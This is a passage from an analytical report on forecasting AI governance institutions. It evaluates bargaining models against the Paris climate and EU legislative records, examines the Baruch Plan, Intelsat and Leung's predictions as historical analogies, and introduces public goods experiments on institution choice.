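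### Forecasts of the Paris climate agreement

The developers of both models took part in a joint test on the Paris climate talks of December 2015. Sprinz and colleagues divided the negotiations into 13 issues, such as the volume of climate finance and the emissions goal for 2050, and wrote a scale for each. They chose 16 stakeholders, a mix of single countries and negotiating blocs, and estimated their positions from 185 documents and interviews with negotiators. They used their own judgement to assign the salience and flexibility figures and the set of influence scores they used for the comparison.

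They also sent the 13 questions to 104 experts in September 2015, and 38 replied. About a third were researchers and a quarter were negotiators. Most came from Western Europe and other rich countries. They asked each expert to say what would happen, even if the expert wanted something else.

The team published its forecasts in October and November, before the talks opened on 30 November. Sprinz also sent other researchers a link to the Predictioneer's Game forecasts (Sprinz 2015). For the later comparison, the team revised some inputs so that both models used the same data. The predictions it scored therefore differ slightly from those it had published.

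The table gives the average distance between prediction and outcome, in points on the 0–100 scales. The second column leaves out the emissions goals for 2050 and 2100, on which Brazil and China had no clear position.

| Forecast | Mean error, 13 issues | Mean error, 11 issues |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 38 experts | 14.92 | 11.64 |
| Exchange Model, trades only between related issues | 18.62 | 17.10 |
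| Guessing 50 on every issue | 18.85 | 15.91 |
| Predictioneer's Game | 19.54 | 18.02 |
| Individual experts, on average | 20.75 | 21.45 |
| Exchange Model, trades across all issues | 24.38 | 22.45 |

The row for guessing 50 is not from the study, but it can be calculated from the published outcomes. Across all 13 issues, only the restricted version of the Exchange Model beat this guess, and by less than a quarter of a point. Across the 11 issues with better data, no version of either model beat it. Compromises tend to end up near the middle of a scale that runs between the extreme proposals, so a model is worth using only if it predicts outcomes better than the midpoint does.

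The experts' average did improve on it, but the study's main finding about the experts is weaker than it looks. Sprinz and colleagues report that the average was more accurate than individual experts on all 13 issues and call the difference highly significant. The error of an average can never be larger than the average of the individual errors, so only the size of the gap (nearly six points) is informative. For example, if one expert predicts 0, another predicts 100 and the outcome is 50, each is wrong by 50 but their average is exactly right.

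None of the differences between the experts' average and the models was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 13 issues, all from one negotiation. The averages also hide large differences on some issues. On the goal for 2100, the experts' average was 33, the models predicted between 85 and 91, and the agreement's goal of zero net emissions corresponded to 80. On the volume of climate finance, the experts' average was 17, the models predicted between 41 and 60, and the outcome was 20.

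Scoring the outcome of the Paris conference was also difficult. Sprinz and colleagues asked 12 outside experts to score the agreement, and six did. Their scores differed by more than 20 points on eight of the 13 issues. The researchers then scored the text themselves, twice, with nearly identical results, and listed the articles that supported each score. However, they already knew their predictions, and two independent readers might have disagreed more. A negotiator told them that much of the next conference, in Bonn in May 2016, was spent working out what had been decided in Paris. If experts can differ by 20 points over the outcome, a difference of one or two points between forecasts means very little.

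The Paris forecasts also tested the models only on the contents of an agreement. Before the 2009 Copenhagen summit, Stokman and Bueno de Mesquita had each correctly forecast that it would not produce a strong binding deal. Those two forecasts did address adoption, but they concerned a single event. Håkon Sælen, one of the Paris researchers, said in Pashley's *‘Predictioneers’ forecast Paris climate talks outcome with game theory* that events can shift "the mood in the room" and that the models cannot capture this. A forecaster can change the inputs after an event, as in the audit example, but has to work out the new positions without the model's help.

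### Tests on European Union laws

Researchers have tested the models on many more cases in the EU. *The European Union Decides* (2006), edited by Thomson, Stokman, Achen and König, compared a wide range of models on the same 66 legislative proposals from the European Commission, which the Council of Ministers discussed in 1999 and 2000. The proposals contained 162 disputed issues with known outcomes, from health warnings on tobacco to funding for student exchanges. Interviews with 125 experts supplied the positions of the 15 member states, the Commission and the European Parliament on these issues, and how much each issue mattered to them.

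The weighted average predicted best. *Evidence with insight*, the book's concluding chapter (Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén 2006), reports that the Exchange Model did not improve on it. An earlier version of Bueno de Mesquita's model did much worse than either, and only slightly better than models based on the formal voting procedure. That version had done well in a 1994 comparison on a small set of EU decisions, but Schneider and colleagues attribute that result to luck.

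Even the best of these models, the weighted average, predicted outcomes only modestly well. Dijkstra and colleagues report that its mean error was 23.70 points on 148 of the issues. Its predictions correlated with the outcomes at 0.47, so they accounted for about 22% of the variation. The correlation was 0.43 for the Exchange Model and 0.35 for Bueno de Mesquita's, though not on exactly the same issues. The EU errors aren't directly comparable with those from Paris, because the EU scales ran between the most extreme positions any actor held, while the Paris scales included options that perhaps nobody was demanding.

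Schneider and colleagues explain the result by noting that EU member states try to reach unanimous decisions even when a majority could legally outvote the rest. A government that gives way today can expect others to do the same when it cares more, so nobody gains much from threats. The Exchange Model's predicted trades between pairs of governments would have harmed others about twice as much as they helped them, making consensus harder.

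The ranking was different for the about 30 issues with only two possible outcomes, which are closer to the question of whether an institution will be adopted. Dijkstra and colleagues counted a prediction below 50 as one outcome and anything else as the other. The weighted average was right 64% of the time, not clearly better than tossing a coin, and the Exchange Model was right 88% of the time. The researchers suggest that trades are simpler on such issues because each side just promises its vote. The sample is small, but the result gives some reason to try the Exchange Model on yes-or-no questions.

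Dijkstra and colleagues also built a version of the model that excludes trades that harm other members of the groups making them. Its mean error was 23.35, statistically indistinguishable from 23.70, although in a regression the new version explained some variation that the weighted average missed. Naurin and Thomson report that a model using information about which countries' representatives work together predicted EU decisions better than a baseline without it. Such additions may improve predictions, but the gains need to be confirmed on decisions the modellers have not seen.

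Later work has mostly supported the weighted average. *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms* (Franchino and Mariotto, 2022) studied reforms between 1997 and 2013, when failure to agree would have had severe consequences, and confirmed that the weighted average was accurate. A procedural model also did well once it accounted for those consequences, though it was more sensitive to errors in the data. Slapin argued in 2014 that measurement error might explain why procedural models seemed to do badly, but *Testing models of legislative decision making with measurement error* argues that his result depends on an unrealistic assumption about how preferences differ among EU decision-makers.

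Bueno de Mesquita objects that the EU is a poor place to test a model of coercion. In 2011 he ran the Predictioneer's Game on the same EU data and reported that it beat the other models in most tests, with its biggest advantage on the issues closest to coercive politics. His objection is reasonable, but he was testing his own model on outcomes that were already known. The Paris forecasts are better evidence because they were made in advance, and the game did no better than its rivals in them.

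### The claim of 90% accuracy

Sprinz and colleagues state that Bueno de Mesquita's Predictioneer's Game and its predecessors predict outcomes correctly more than 90% of the time, which would make them far more accurate than anything in the Paris or EU tests.

The 90% figure seems to come mainly from Stanley Feder, a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) analyst who evaluated the older model for the agency. A Hoover Institution magazine profile quotes Feder as saying that the CIA tested the model on "scores of issues" before the events happened and found it accurate 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita puts the total at more than 1,700 cases. He admits that it is unclear what 90% means, since most of the published assessments don't include how accuracy was measured.

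Green pointed out in 2002 that, according to Feder's own report, the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time. If so, the model might have added nothing. Bueno de Mesquita replies that Green left out part of the report, in which Feder distinguished between pointing in the right direction and hitting the "bull's eye". The model hit the bull's eye about 60% of the time and the analysts half as often. Feder also found that when the model and the analysts disagreed, the model was right.

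This answers Green well and suggests that the model was useful to the CIA. But it also means that the 60% figure is more impressive than the 90%, because the analysts also passed the test that the 90% refers to. Outsiders would need the individual forecasts and outcomes to check either number.

How accurate the Paris forecasts were depends heavily on how large an error still counts as accurate. The Predictioneer's Game came within 10 points of the outcome on four of the 13 issues (31%) and within 20 points on eight (62%). Its accuracy reaches 90% only if errors of up to 35 points are allowed. By that standard, guessing 50 on every issue would also have been accurate on more than 90% of them.

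A high success rate may also reflect easy questions. Someone could have ignored the actors, predicted that none of the six international AI bodies in the earlier table would be binding and in force by the end of 2026, and been right about at least five of them, an accuracy of at least 83%.

Feder evaluated Bueno de Mesquita's older model, which has a much simpler structure than the Predictioneer's Game, so the newer model can't be assumed to have the same accuracy. The older model also did poorly on EU laws. *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2004) called comparative tests of accuracy "exceptionally rare" in political science. Until there are more of them, the Paris and EU comparisons deserve more weight than the 90% figure.

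### Applying the models to AI

None of these tests concerned AI, so they give only indirect evidence of how the models would perform on AI governance. Some of the conditions that helped the weighted average perform well in the EU are missing between the United States and China, which have no norm of unanimity and may each be willing to end talks without a deal. Before relying on the formula, a forecaster should check that the predicted outcome meets the acceptance condition.

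AI negotiations may also have fewer important actors, so errors in estimating their positions would cancel out less. Suppose a forecaster's estimates are typically wrong by 15 points, in unrelated directions. With 16 equally weighted actors, these errors would typically make the prediction wrong by about 4 points, compared with about 9 for the three actors in the audit example. If every estimate is 15 points too high, perhaps because every government exaggerates its support for audits, the prediction will be 15 points too high however many actors there are.

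Some actors have hardly formed a position yet. Trump's "minimum guardrails", which he and Xi left undefined, could fall almost anywhere on the lower half of the audit scale. Sprinz and colleagues found gaps even for Paris, although governments had spent years submitting written positions beforehand. For AI, a forecaster might do better to enter a range for each position and see how much the prediction varies.

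Influence is harder to estimate without an established voting rule. In the EU tests, modellers used the Shapley–Shubik index, which counts how often each actor would turn a losing coalition into a winning one if actors joined one at a time, in every possible order. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would have a majority of the votes, so the index would give it all the influence over ordinary decisions, and the weighted average would equal the American position. But while states were still negotiating the project, every ally whose consent was essential would have some influence.

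The models produce a point on a scale, but a forecast of adoption needs a probability. In the audit example, the question might be whether the outcome will reach 50, where audits become compulsory for the largest developers. If the only uncertainty comes from the 15-point errors in the positions, and those errors follow a bell curve, a prediction of 42.9 implies a 21% chance of reaching 50. But the models in the Paris test had mean errors of around 20 points even with carefully researched inputs, and an error of that size raises the chance to about 39%.

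## Reconstructing how earlier institutions were chosen

Historical reconstruction means working out from surviving drafts, private memos and voting records why governments or companies chose one institution over its rivals. Historians can sometimes also learn from these records why nobody seriously considered some of the options. Bargaining models can't explain that, because they predict the outcome of a negotiation only after somebody has supplied the options and the actors' positions. Once the historical reasons are known, a forecaster asks whether they also apply to AI.

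### The procedure

A reconstruction has four steps:

1. List the options open at the time, including those that later histories barely mention and the option of doing nothing.
2. Trace from the records who rejected each losing option, and why.
3. Ask what change in circumstances would have reversed the choice. This identifies the conditions on which the choice depended.
4. Check which of those conditions hold for AI.

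The third step is the hardest because nobody can rerun the past with one thing changed. The best evidence comes from actors who nearly chose differently, who said in private what would have changed their minds, or who switched course when a condition changed. Without such evidence, a claim about what would have reversed a choice is an educated guess.

The United States took the lead in both cases below. Its 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy failed, but in 1964 it founded an international satellite system largely on its own terms.

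### The Baruch Plan and its weaker successor

In late 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Many of the scientists who had built them expected an arms race, and some officials were willing to give up the monopoly to prevent one. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the seven most influential plans for doing so.

| Plan | Date | Main terms | What became of it |
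|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr | July 1944 | Tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start talks | Roosevelt and Churchill did not take it up |
| Bush–Conant | September 1944 | Share scientific information, with international inspections | Bush wrote a fuller plan a year later |
| Bush | November 1945 | Proceed in stages, ending with the US converting its bombs to peaceful uses | The Secretary of State adopted a modified version |
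| Cohen–Pasvolsky | December 1945 | Similar stages, but each could begin before the last was complete | The US presented it to the Soviet Union in Moscow |
| Acheson–Lilienthal | March 1946 | A UN authority owns all fissionable raw materials and does all dangerous work | Baruch rewrote it |
| Baruch | June 1946 | A weaker authority, with punishments that no country could veto | The Soviet Union blocked it |
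| Gromyko | June 1946 | A ban, with all bombs destroyed within three months | The US found it unacceptable |

Governments could also make no agreement and build their own bombs, which is what they did.

The Acheson–Lilienthal plan was the most detailed. Its drafters, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspectors alone could not stop a country from cheating. They wanted an international authority to own the mines and run the reactors. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that none would have a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment.

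Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, made the plan harsher. He presented his version on 14 June 1946 as a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He wanted swift punishment for violators and no Security Council veto on atomic matters, and he left most mining and refining to private companies.

Baruch's plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets while the United States still had its bombs and could abandon the process without losing much. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Five days later, Andrei Gromyko made a counter-proposal that reversed the order by requiring the United States to disarm early.

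An invented example shows why the order of the steps mattered. Suppose the Soviet Union valued the completed plan at 10, its own bomb programme at 5, and revealing its resources before the United States pulled out at −4. If *p* is the probability that the Americans would finish the process, the Soviet Union should accept only if 10*p* − 4(1 − *p*) ≥ 5, which requires *p* to be at least 64%. Smaller stages that cut the possible loss from 4 to 1 would lower the threshold only to 55%. If the loss stayed at 4 but the bomb programme were worth 1 instead of 5, the threshold would be 36%. On these numbers, the value of the Soviet bomb programme was a bigger obstacle to agreement than the order of the steps.

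In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions were widely understood as a veto.

Giving way on the Security Council veto probably wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan, even though Baruch fought hardest over it. With or without a veto, the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement was war. By the middle of 1946, both sides were also negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that removing any one of its causes would not have prevented it.

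They also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock to the decision-making could have produced a different outcome. These two judgements seem to conflict, but they may apply to different periods. Better choices in 1944 or 1945, such as telling Stalin about the bomb as Bohr had suggested, could conceivably have changed what followed. It is hard to see what could have done so by the time of the vote. Historians also know much less about Soviet deliberations than American ones, so this reconstruction is weaker on the Soviet side.

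The talks continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and the IAEA followed in 1957 with much weaker powers, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong. President Eisenhower had proposed the agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. By then both superpowers had bombs, and the agency required neither to give them up. It offered other countries help with civilian nuclear power, and it owned no mines. Each superpower could accept it with little effect on its own weapons programme.

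A forecaster in June 1946 would have been right to predict an international atomic agency by the end of 1957, but wrong to predict that it would own the world's uranium. The main lesson may be that governments adopted a weaker version of the proposal eleven years later, after the danger it was meant to prevent had arrived.

Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences between atomic energy and AI. The table applies the most relevant ones, along with the conditions that seem to have decided the outcome.

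| Condition in 1946 | Does it hold for AI in 2026? |
|---|---|
| Governments controlled the technology | No. Private companies lead, and AI is already a large business |
| The public had seen the danger | No. There has been nothing like Hiroshima |
| Controlling a physical material would control the technology | Partly. Software is easy to copy, but few companies can make advanced chips |
| The two main powers distrusted each other | Yes, though they trade far more than the US and the Soviet Union did |
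| The rival power had a good alternative to agreeing | Probably. China has its own AI companies and is developing its own chips |

The first three conditions help explain how such a radical plan became official American policy. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) makes a similar point about materials, since nuclear energy uses well-defined techniques and specific materials that are unevenly distributed around the world. The last two conditions help explain why the plan failed. AI mostly lacks the first three conditions and has the last two, so a binding US–China system of joint control looks less likely than the Baruch Plan did in early 1946.

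Another reason for pessimism is that governments may go on wanting more AI. A country that can be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau in the strategic value of AI. They also think, however, that relations between today's great powers are less zero-sum, which would make a limited agreement easier.

### Intelsat

Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and ran a global network of communications satellites. MacAskill and Hadshar give an unusually full account of the alternatives that American officials considered.

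By 1960 the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the country could win. They recommended a moon landing and a global satellite system, and he announced both in May. The administration then spent much of the year arguing about who should own the system:

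- The telephone company AT&T could have built it. Officials expected this to happen if they did nothing, but they thought AT&T would serve only rich countries and would have a monopoly.
- The Defense Department preferred private ownership, because it thought that passing a law would take too long.
- The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with foreign governments itself. The Justice Department also wanted it, to avoid a monopoly.

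Congress passed a compromise, the Communications Satellite Act of 1962. The act created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees on its 15-member board and a mandate to work with other countries. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that created Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager.

Votes depended on each country's expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from its international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American estimate because it then included calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that it would never have less than 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5% of the votes to come from other members, which was impossible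 without the support of at least one European country.

The Europeans' power to block decisions was weaker than this suggests. For some of those decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5% between them, so if all three sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay such a decision but not stop it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

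The allies accepted these terms partly because the agreements were temporary. The United States had promised to renegotiate and expected to get worse terms the second time. Talks began in 1969, and the final agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and ended COMSAT's management role after a transition. The network had reached global coverage before the final agreements took effect, in time to broadcast the 1969 moon landing. A forecaster who asked only about the final agreements would have waited almost nine years for them, even though the institution was operating for most of that time.

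The United States chose a joint satellite system because it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence in developing countries, and a system imposed by one country would have been poor propaganda. Washington also needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them. It didn't need partners for the technology or the money. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the interim agreements and raised $200 million from its first sale of shares. Foreign governments hadn't pressed for a joint system either.

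The most important condition therefore seems to have been the Cold War contest for influence. Without it, officials would have had much less reason to keep AT&T from controlling the system. Later events partly support this. American interest in using satellites to gain influence abroad faded after the Cold War, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. But Intelsat was also losing business to fibre-optic cables and regional satellites, so the end of the Cold War doesn't fully explain the change.

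Another condition was that the European governments had no good alternative. They considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they didn't have the technology. If they had had better rockets, they could have demanded more votes or stayed out.

The competition between the United States and China to supply other countries with AI is a fairly close equivalent of the contest for influence. But American companies can already sell AI services abroad without a joint organisation, and their customers don't need to build ground stations. MacAskill and Hadshar reply that the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites. This is true of chips, but a supplier can sell chips without receiving a vote in a joint organisation.

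The clearest difference is the position of private companies. AT&T didn't yet have a global satellite network when Congress created COMSAT, so the law took away only a potential business. AI developers already have products, investors and lobbyists. A joint project that replaced them would meet far more resistance than COMSAT did.

### What separates the two cases

Several differences could explain why Intelsat succeeded and the Baruch Plan failed. The Baruch Plan would eventually have required the United States to give up its most powerful weapon, whereas Intelsat gave it a guaranteed majority. The Baruch Plan needed the Soviet Union's consent, while Intelsat's founders could go ahead without the consent of any hostile power. The Soviet Union could also build its own bomb as an alternative to joining, while the Europeans could not launch their own network.

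All of these differences favoured Intelsat, so comparing the two cases can't show which one mattered most. A third case with a different combination would help, such as a successful agreement between enemies who each had good alternatives. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 comes close. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. On this view, a rival can be brought to agree when the agreement mainly restricts others.

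Forecasters can apply this to AI proposals. An inspection treaty that restricts American and Chinese companies looks like the Baruch Plan. An agreement between the two governments to keep dangerous models away from terrorists or smaller states looks more like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so forecasters should probably consider it more likely to be adopted.

### Leung's predictions for AI

Leung's doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), is the fullest attempt to use this kind of history to make predictions about AI. Leung argues that there is a pattern in the politics of what she calls strategic general purpose technologies, which have many uses, great economic value and military importance.

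Her model has three actors: the state, firms and researchers. Their power depends on who funds research, who can innovate, what the law allows and how worried the public is. In the first phase, "emergence and promise", researchers make the breakthroughs, often with government money. In the second, "commercialisation and proliferation", firms take over the funding and most of the innovation. In the third, "consolidation and contestation", the state uses the law to regain control, especially over what leaves the country, and researchers lose influence.

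Leung compared the model with the American history of aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography. Her summary tables list 24 expected patterns for each technology, such as the state's share of research funding falling over time. Counting the entries gives 21 matches for cryptography, 18 for biotechnology and 14 for aerospace, or 53 out of 72 (74%). This total slightly overstates how well the model fits, because some patterns, such as firms pursuing profit throughout, were almost certain to hold.

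She explains most of the mismatches by three circumstances that the model left out:

- Aerospace and cryptography began as defence technologies, so security mattered to the state from the start. Biotechnology began as a civilian one, and the state began to focus on its risks much later, largely because of fears about bioterrorism.
- Aerospace firms depend on government contracts. The state therefore kept more power over them than the model predicts, and researchers had less independence.
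- The public and researchers criticised some firms much more than others. Apple and Google publicly refused to help the National Security Agency, while less visible companies supplied it with user data.

These explanations are plausible, but Leung found them after seeing where the model went wrong. AI offers a better test because she made her predictions in July 2019, before most of the relevant events. She classed AI as a civilian technology in its second phase.

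| Prediction | Events by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Laws will increasingly constrain AI firms | New duties in the EU and California, but no comprehensive federal law | Mostly right |
| The state will press firms to serve defence | Large defence contracts and an open dispute with Anthropic | Right |
| Some firms will sell to the military willingly and others will refuse | Nearly all the leading firms sell, but they disagree about the terms | Partly right |
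| The state will use export controls | Restrictions on advanced chips since October 2022 | Right |
| Researchers will lose influence | Employees still organise, with mixed results | Unresolved |

Of the predictions that came true, the one about legislation is the least straightforward. Leung models the American state as one actor that increasingly uses the law to control firms, but California and New York passed laws while the White House tried to override state rules. Firms face more legal constraints than in 2019, but anyone who had used the model to predict a federal licensing agency would have been wrong so far.

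The Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. This is a very clear example of government pressure on a developer. Leung had expected the companies willing to sell to the military to be mainly traditional contractors and companies the public rarely noticed, but by 2025 they included the best-known AI developers.

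Export controls were Leung's most successful prediction. They also had the best historical support, because in all three of her cases, as the technology matured, the state tried harder to stop firms from spreading it. The prediction was not very difficult, though, since the Commerce Department had announced in November 2018 that it was considering controls on AI. Leung also expected controls to work poorly for software and to meet resistance from firms. The US government has applied them mostly to hardware, and in May 2025 it withdrew a rule that would have covered the weights of some advanced models.

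The prediction about researchers had the weakest support. Leung's model includes tighter legal limits on researchers and growing conflict between researchers and firms over ethics, but both appeared only in biotechnology. She expected researchers' influence to fall as firms became better at innovating and paid for more of the research.

When she was writing, employees seemed to be gaining power. In 2018 over 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. Google also largely gave up a censored search engine for China after staff objected. Three other campaigns failed. Amazon kept selling facial recognition to the police despite a letter from its employees, and Microsoft rejected two similar demands.

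Since then, employees have had at least one major success. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within days. This shows that researchers can be powerful when they are hard to replace and almost unanimous. But they were also defending the company's leadership and, for many of them, the value of their shares, so the episode is weaker evidence about whether they could force a company to give up revenue.

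In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter, which shows that employees are still willing to organise. Leung's prediction was about their influence, though, and the number of signatures doesn't measure that. It is also about a quarter of the number who signed the Maven letter at Google alone. The letter would count against her prediction only if someone could identify a decision that a company or government made differently because of it. OpenAI paused training in August and September, but the July attack on Hugging Face is enough to explain those pauses.

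Google's later behaviour fits Leung's view better. Its employees' Maven protest led it to pledge in 2018 not to build AI weapons, but it dropped the pledge in February 2025.

Leung gave no probabilities or deadlines, so these predictions cannot be given Brier scores. They also concern the direction of events more than particular institutions. A forecaster using the model would have had no reason to expect AI safety institutes, and Leung left open what kind of global governance would result. She deliberately made her predictions conservative and warned that AI might be an exception because its companies might be unusually powerful or its research community unusually well organised. Her record suggests that history can be a good guide to what governments will try to control but is less useful for predicting what form that control will take.

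### Structured analogies

Leung spent years on three cases. A forecaster with less time can ask people who already know relevant cases. Green and Armstrong (2007) tested a procedure for this in *Structured analogies for forecasting*. Experts list similar past situations, rate how similar each is to the current case, and match its outcome to one of the current case's possible outcomes. Someone else then derives the forecast from their answers, which makes it harder for an expert to start from a conclusion and look for a precedent.

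Suppose an expert wants to predict what kind of international institution will control AGI. The similarity ratings, out of 10, are invented.

| Analogy | Similarity | Equivalent outcome for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 7 | No agreement |
| IAEA in 1957 | 5 | Weak agency |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 4 | Weak agency |
| Intelsat | 2 | Joint project |

If the administrator uses only the most similar analogy, the forecast is that there will be no agreement. If the administrator instead weights each analogy by its rating, a weak agency gets 9 of the 18 points (50%), no agreement gets 39% and a joint project gets 11%. The administrator should therefore choose the rule before seeing the ratings.

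Green and Armstrong tested the procedure by asking experts to predict the parties' decisions in eight conflicts. Experts were right 32% of the time without help, little better than chance, and 46% of the time with structured analogies. The figure was 60% for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working together did not improve the experts' results.

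The 60% probably overstates what the procedure can do. Experts who know several similar conflicts, and took part in one, are likely to be better informed than the rest and might have done well without it. It may also be easier to think of analogies for an ordinary conflict than for an unusual one, and ordinary conflicts are presumably easier to predict. Either effect would make this group more accurate even if listing analogies did not help.

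The group's success may also account for much of the overall improvement. For example, if the group made a third of the structured forecasts, the other experts must have been right about 39% of the time for the overall average to be 46%. Those other experts would then have been only seven points more accurate than the unaided experts. A fair test would randomly assign people with this kind of experience to use structured analogies or not.

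The improvement from 32% to 46% is the better estimate of the procedure's effect, though it is based on only eight conflicts, so a couple of unusual ones could change it a lot. The condition of direct experience is hard to meet for AI. Some people have negotiated arms control agreements or run international technical organisations, but nobody has taken part in a negotiation over AGI. A forecaster could still prefer a former IAEA inspector to a scholar who has only read about inspections.

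### Objections to arguing from history

The most obvious objection is that there are too few cases. Zaidi and Dafoe accept this objection to their own study and recommend focusing less on how the episode ended than on what happened during it, such as how officials reacted to new information. One negotiation contains many smaller decisions, and these can show how secrecy or domestic politics affects policy. But because the decisions all involved the same people in the same few years, they can't be used to estimate how often such negotiations succeed.

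Case studies are also biased towards prominent examples, the same bias that distorts base rates. Intelsat has an archive and former employees, but a satellite consortium that governments discussed and dropped would have neither. The Baruch Plan is an exception, a failed proposal that is well documented because its failure was famous.

As with base rates, it helps to choose the cases before looking at the outcomes. Forecasters could, for example, study every technology for which governments seriously discussed international control. Zaidi and Dafoe's list includes chemical and biological weapons, telecommunications and the internet, and they consider aviation between the world wars the next best comparison with atomic energy. Some campaigners then wanted an international air force and international ownership of airlines. Governments created neither, and in 1944 they agreed to set up the International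 Civil Aviation Organization, which coordinates national rules. Aviation and atomic energy thus both ended up with a body much weaker than the boldest proposals. Although two cases aren't many, they are a reason to consider a diluted version of a proposal more likely than the original.

People may also choose the analogy that suits their conclusion, or draw a convenient lesson from a widely used case. It is especially easy to draw different lessons from the Baruch Plan. A foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* recommended studying why the plan failed as preparation for the SALT II arms talks with the Soviet Union. An essay from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, begins with the plan and concludes that the United States and China should keep up cooperative relationships despite their rivalry. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will reject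 any scheme that locks in one country's lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, want to revive the idea of international control from the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

These lessons are compatible, but only the one from Boudreaux and colleagues yields a prediction. That prediction is easy to test, because it would be wrong if China accepted an agreement that preserved an American lead.

Hatz's review suggests that this is typical of the field. She examined 43 works that use nuclear history to learn about AI governance, and defends the comparison against critics who think the technologies are too different. In her view, researchers can use it to find concepts such as deterrence, identify approaches that won't work, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. The differences can also be useful, because they can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

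This is a good defence of the analogy as a tool for designing policy. It helps forecasters less, because two of the three uses don't require the analogy to predict anything. Using it to make ambitious proposals respectable could even cause forecasting errors, if people who have read a lot about an "IAEA for AI" start to think governments are likely to create one. Hatz also excluded works that made no recommendations, so her review can't show how well researchers have used nuclear history purely for prediction.

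Hatz found that the preferred comparison has changed. Earlier studies tended to concentrate on the 1940s, when scientists were trying to anticipate the bomb, while more recent ones often look to the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the regulation of nuclear power. She attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI and suggests that the most relevant analogy may shift faster than researchers can study it. Anyone who bases a forecast for 2030 on a historical case should therefore record which features of AI make the case relevant, and check every year or so whether AI still has them.

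## Laboratory experiments in which participants choose their institutions

Experimenters can run a small negotiation dozens of times and change one condition at a time, which historians cannot do. Economists have used such experiments to find out when people will accept rules that let others punish them. The participants' earnings depend on their choices, unlike those of respondents in a conjoint survey. But the participants are usually students playing for modest sums, so the results are better for testing a theory about institutions than for predicting what a particular government will do.

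### The public goods game

Most of these experiments use a public goods game, in which contributing helps the group but the contributor gets back less than they put in. For example, seven players might receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all seven, including anyone who gave nothing.

If all seven players contribute their 20 tokens, the pot of 140 grows to 224 and each player gets 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. But a contributed token returns only 1.6 ÷ 7, or 0.23 tokens, to the player who gave it. A player who keeps all 20 while the other six contribute everything also gets a 27.4 share of the pot, for a total of 47.4. That is 15.4 more than the player would get under full cooperation, while the six contributors get only 27.4 each. For AI, the players might be developers, and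 the contribution might be a costly safety measure that benefits all of them.

Now suppose the players can see who contributed and can punish one another. A punishment token costs the punisher 1 and takes 3 from the target. If each of the six contributors spends one token on the defector, the defector loses 18 and ends up with 29.4, which is less than the 32 from contributing.

Punishing has the same problem as contributing, because each player would prefer to leave it to the others. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. If only five of the six spend a token on punishment, the defector loses 15 and still comes out 0.4 ahead. Players who cared only about their own earnings would not punish in the last round, and players who expected no punishment would have no reason to join a group that allowed it. Experiments can test whether real people behave this way.

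### Moving to the group with sanctions

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published the best-known test in *Science* in 2006. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk 2007) describes it in detail. Eighty-four people played 30 rounds in seven groups of 12. In every round, each person chose between a sanctioning institution, whose members could punish or reward one another, and an institution without sanctions, then played the public goods game with those who had made the same choice. Everyone received another 20 tokens per round, which members of the sanctioning institution could spend on sanctions. This raised the payoff to 52 when everyone cooperated fully and 40 when everyone free-rode.

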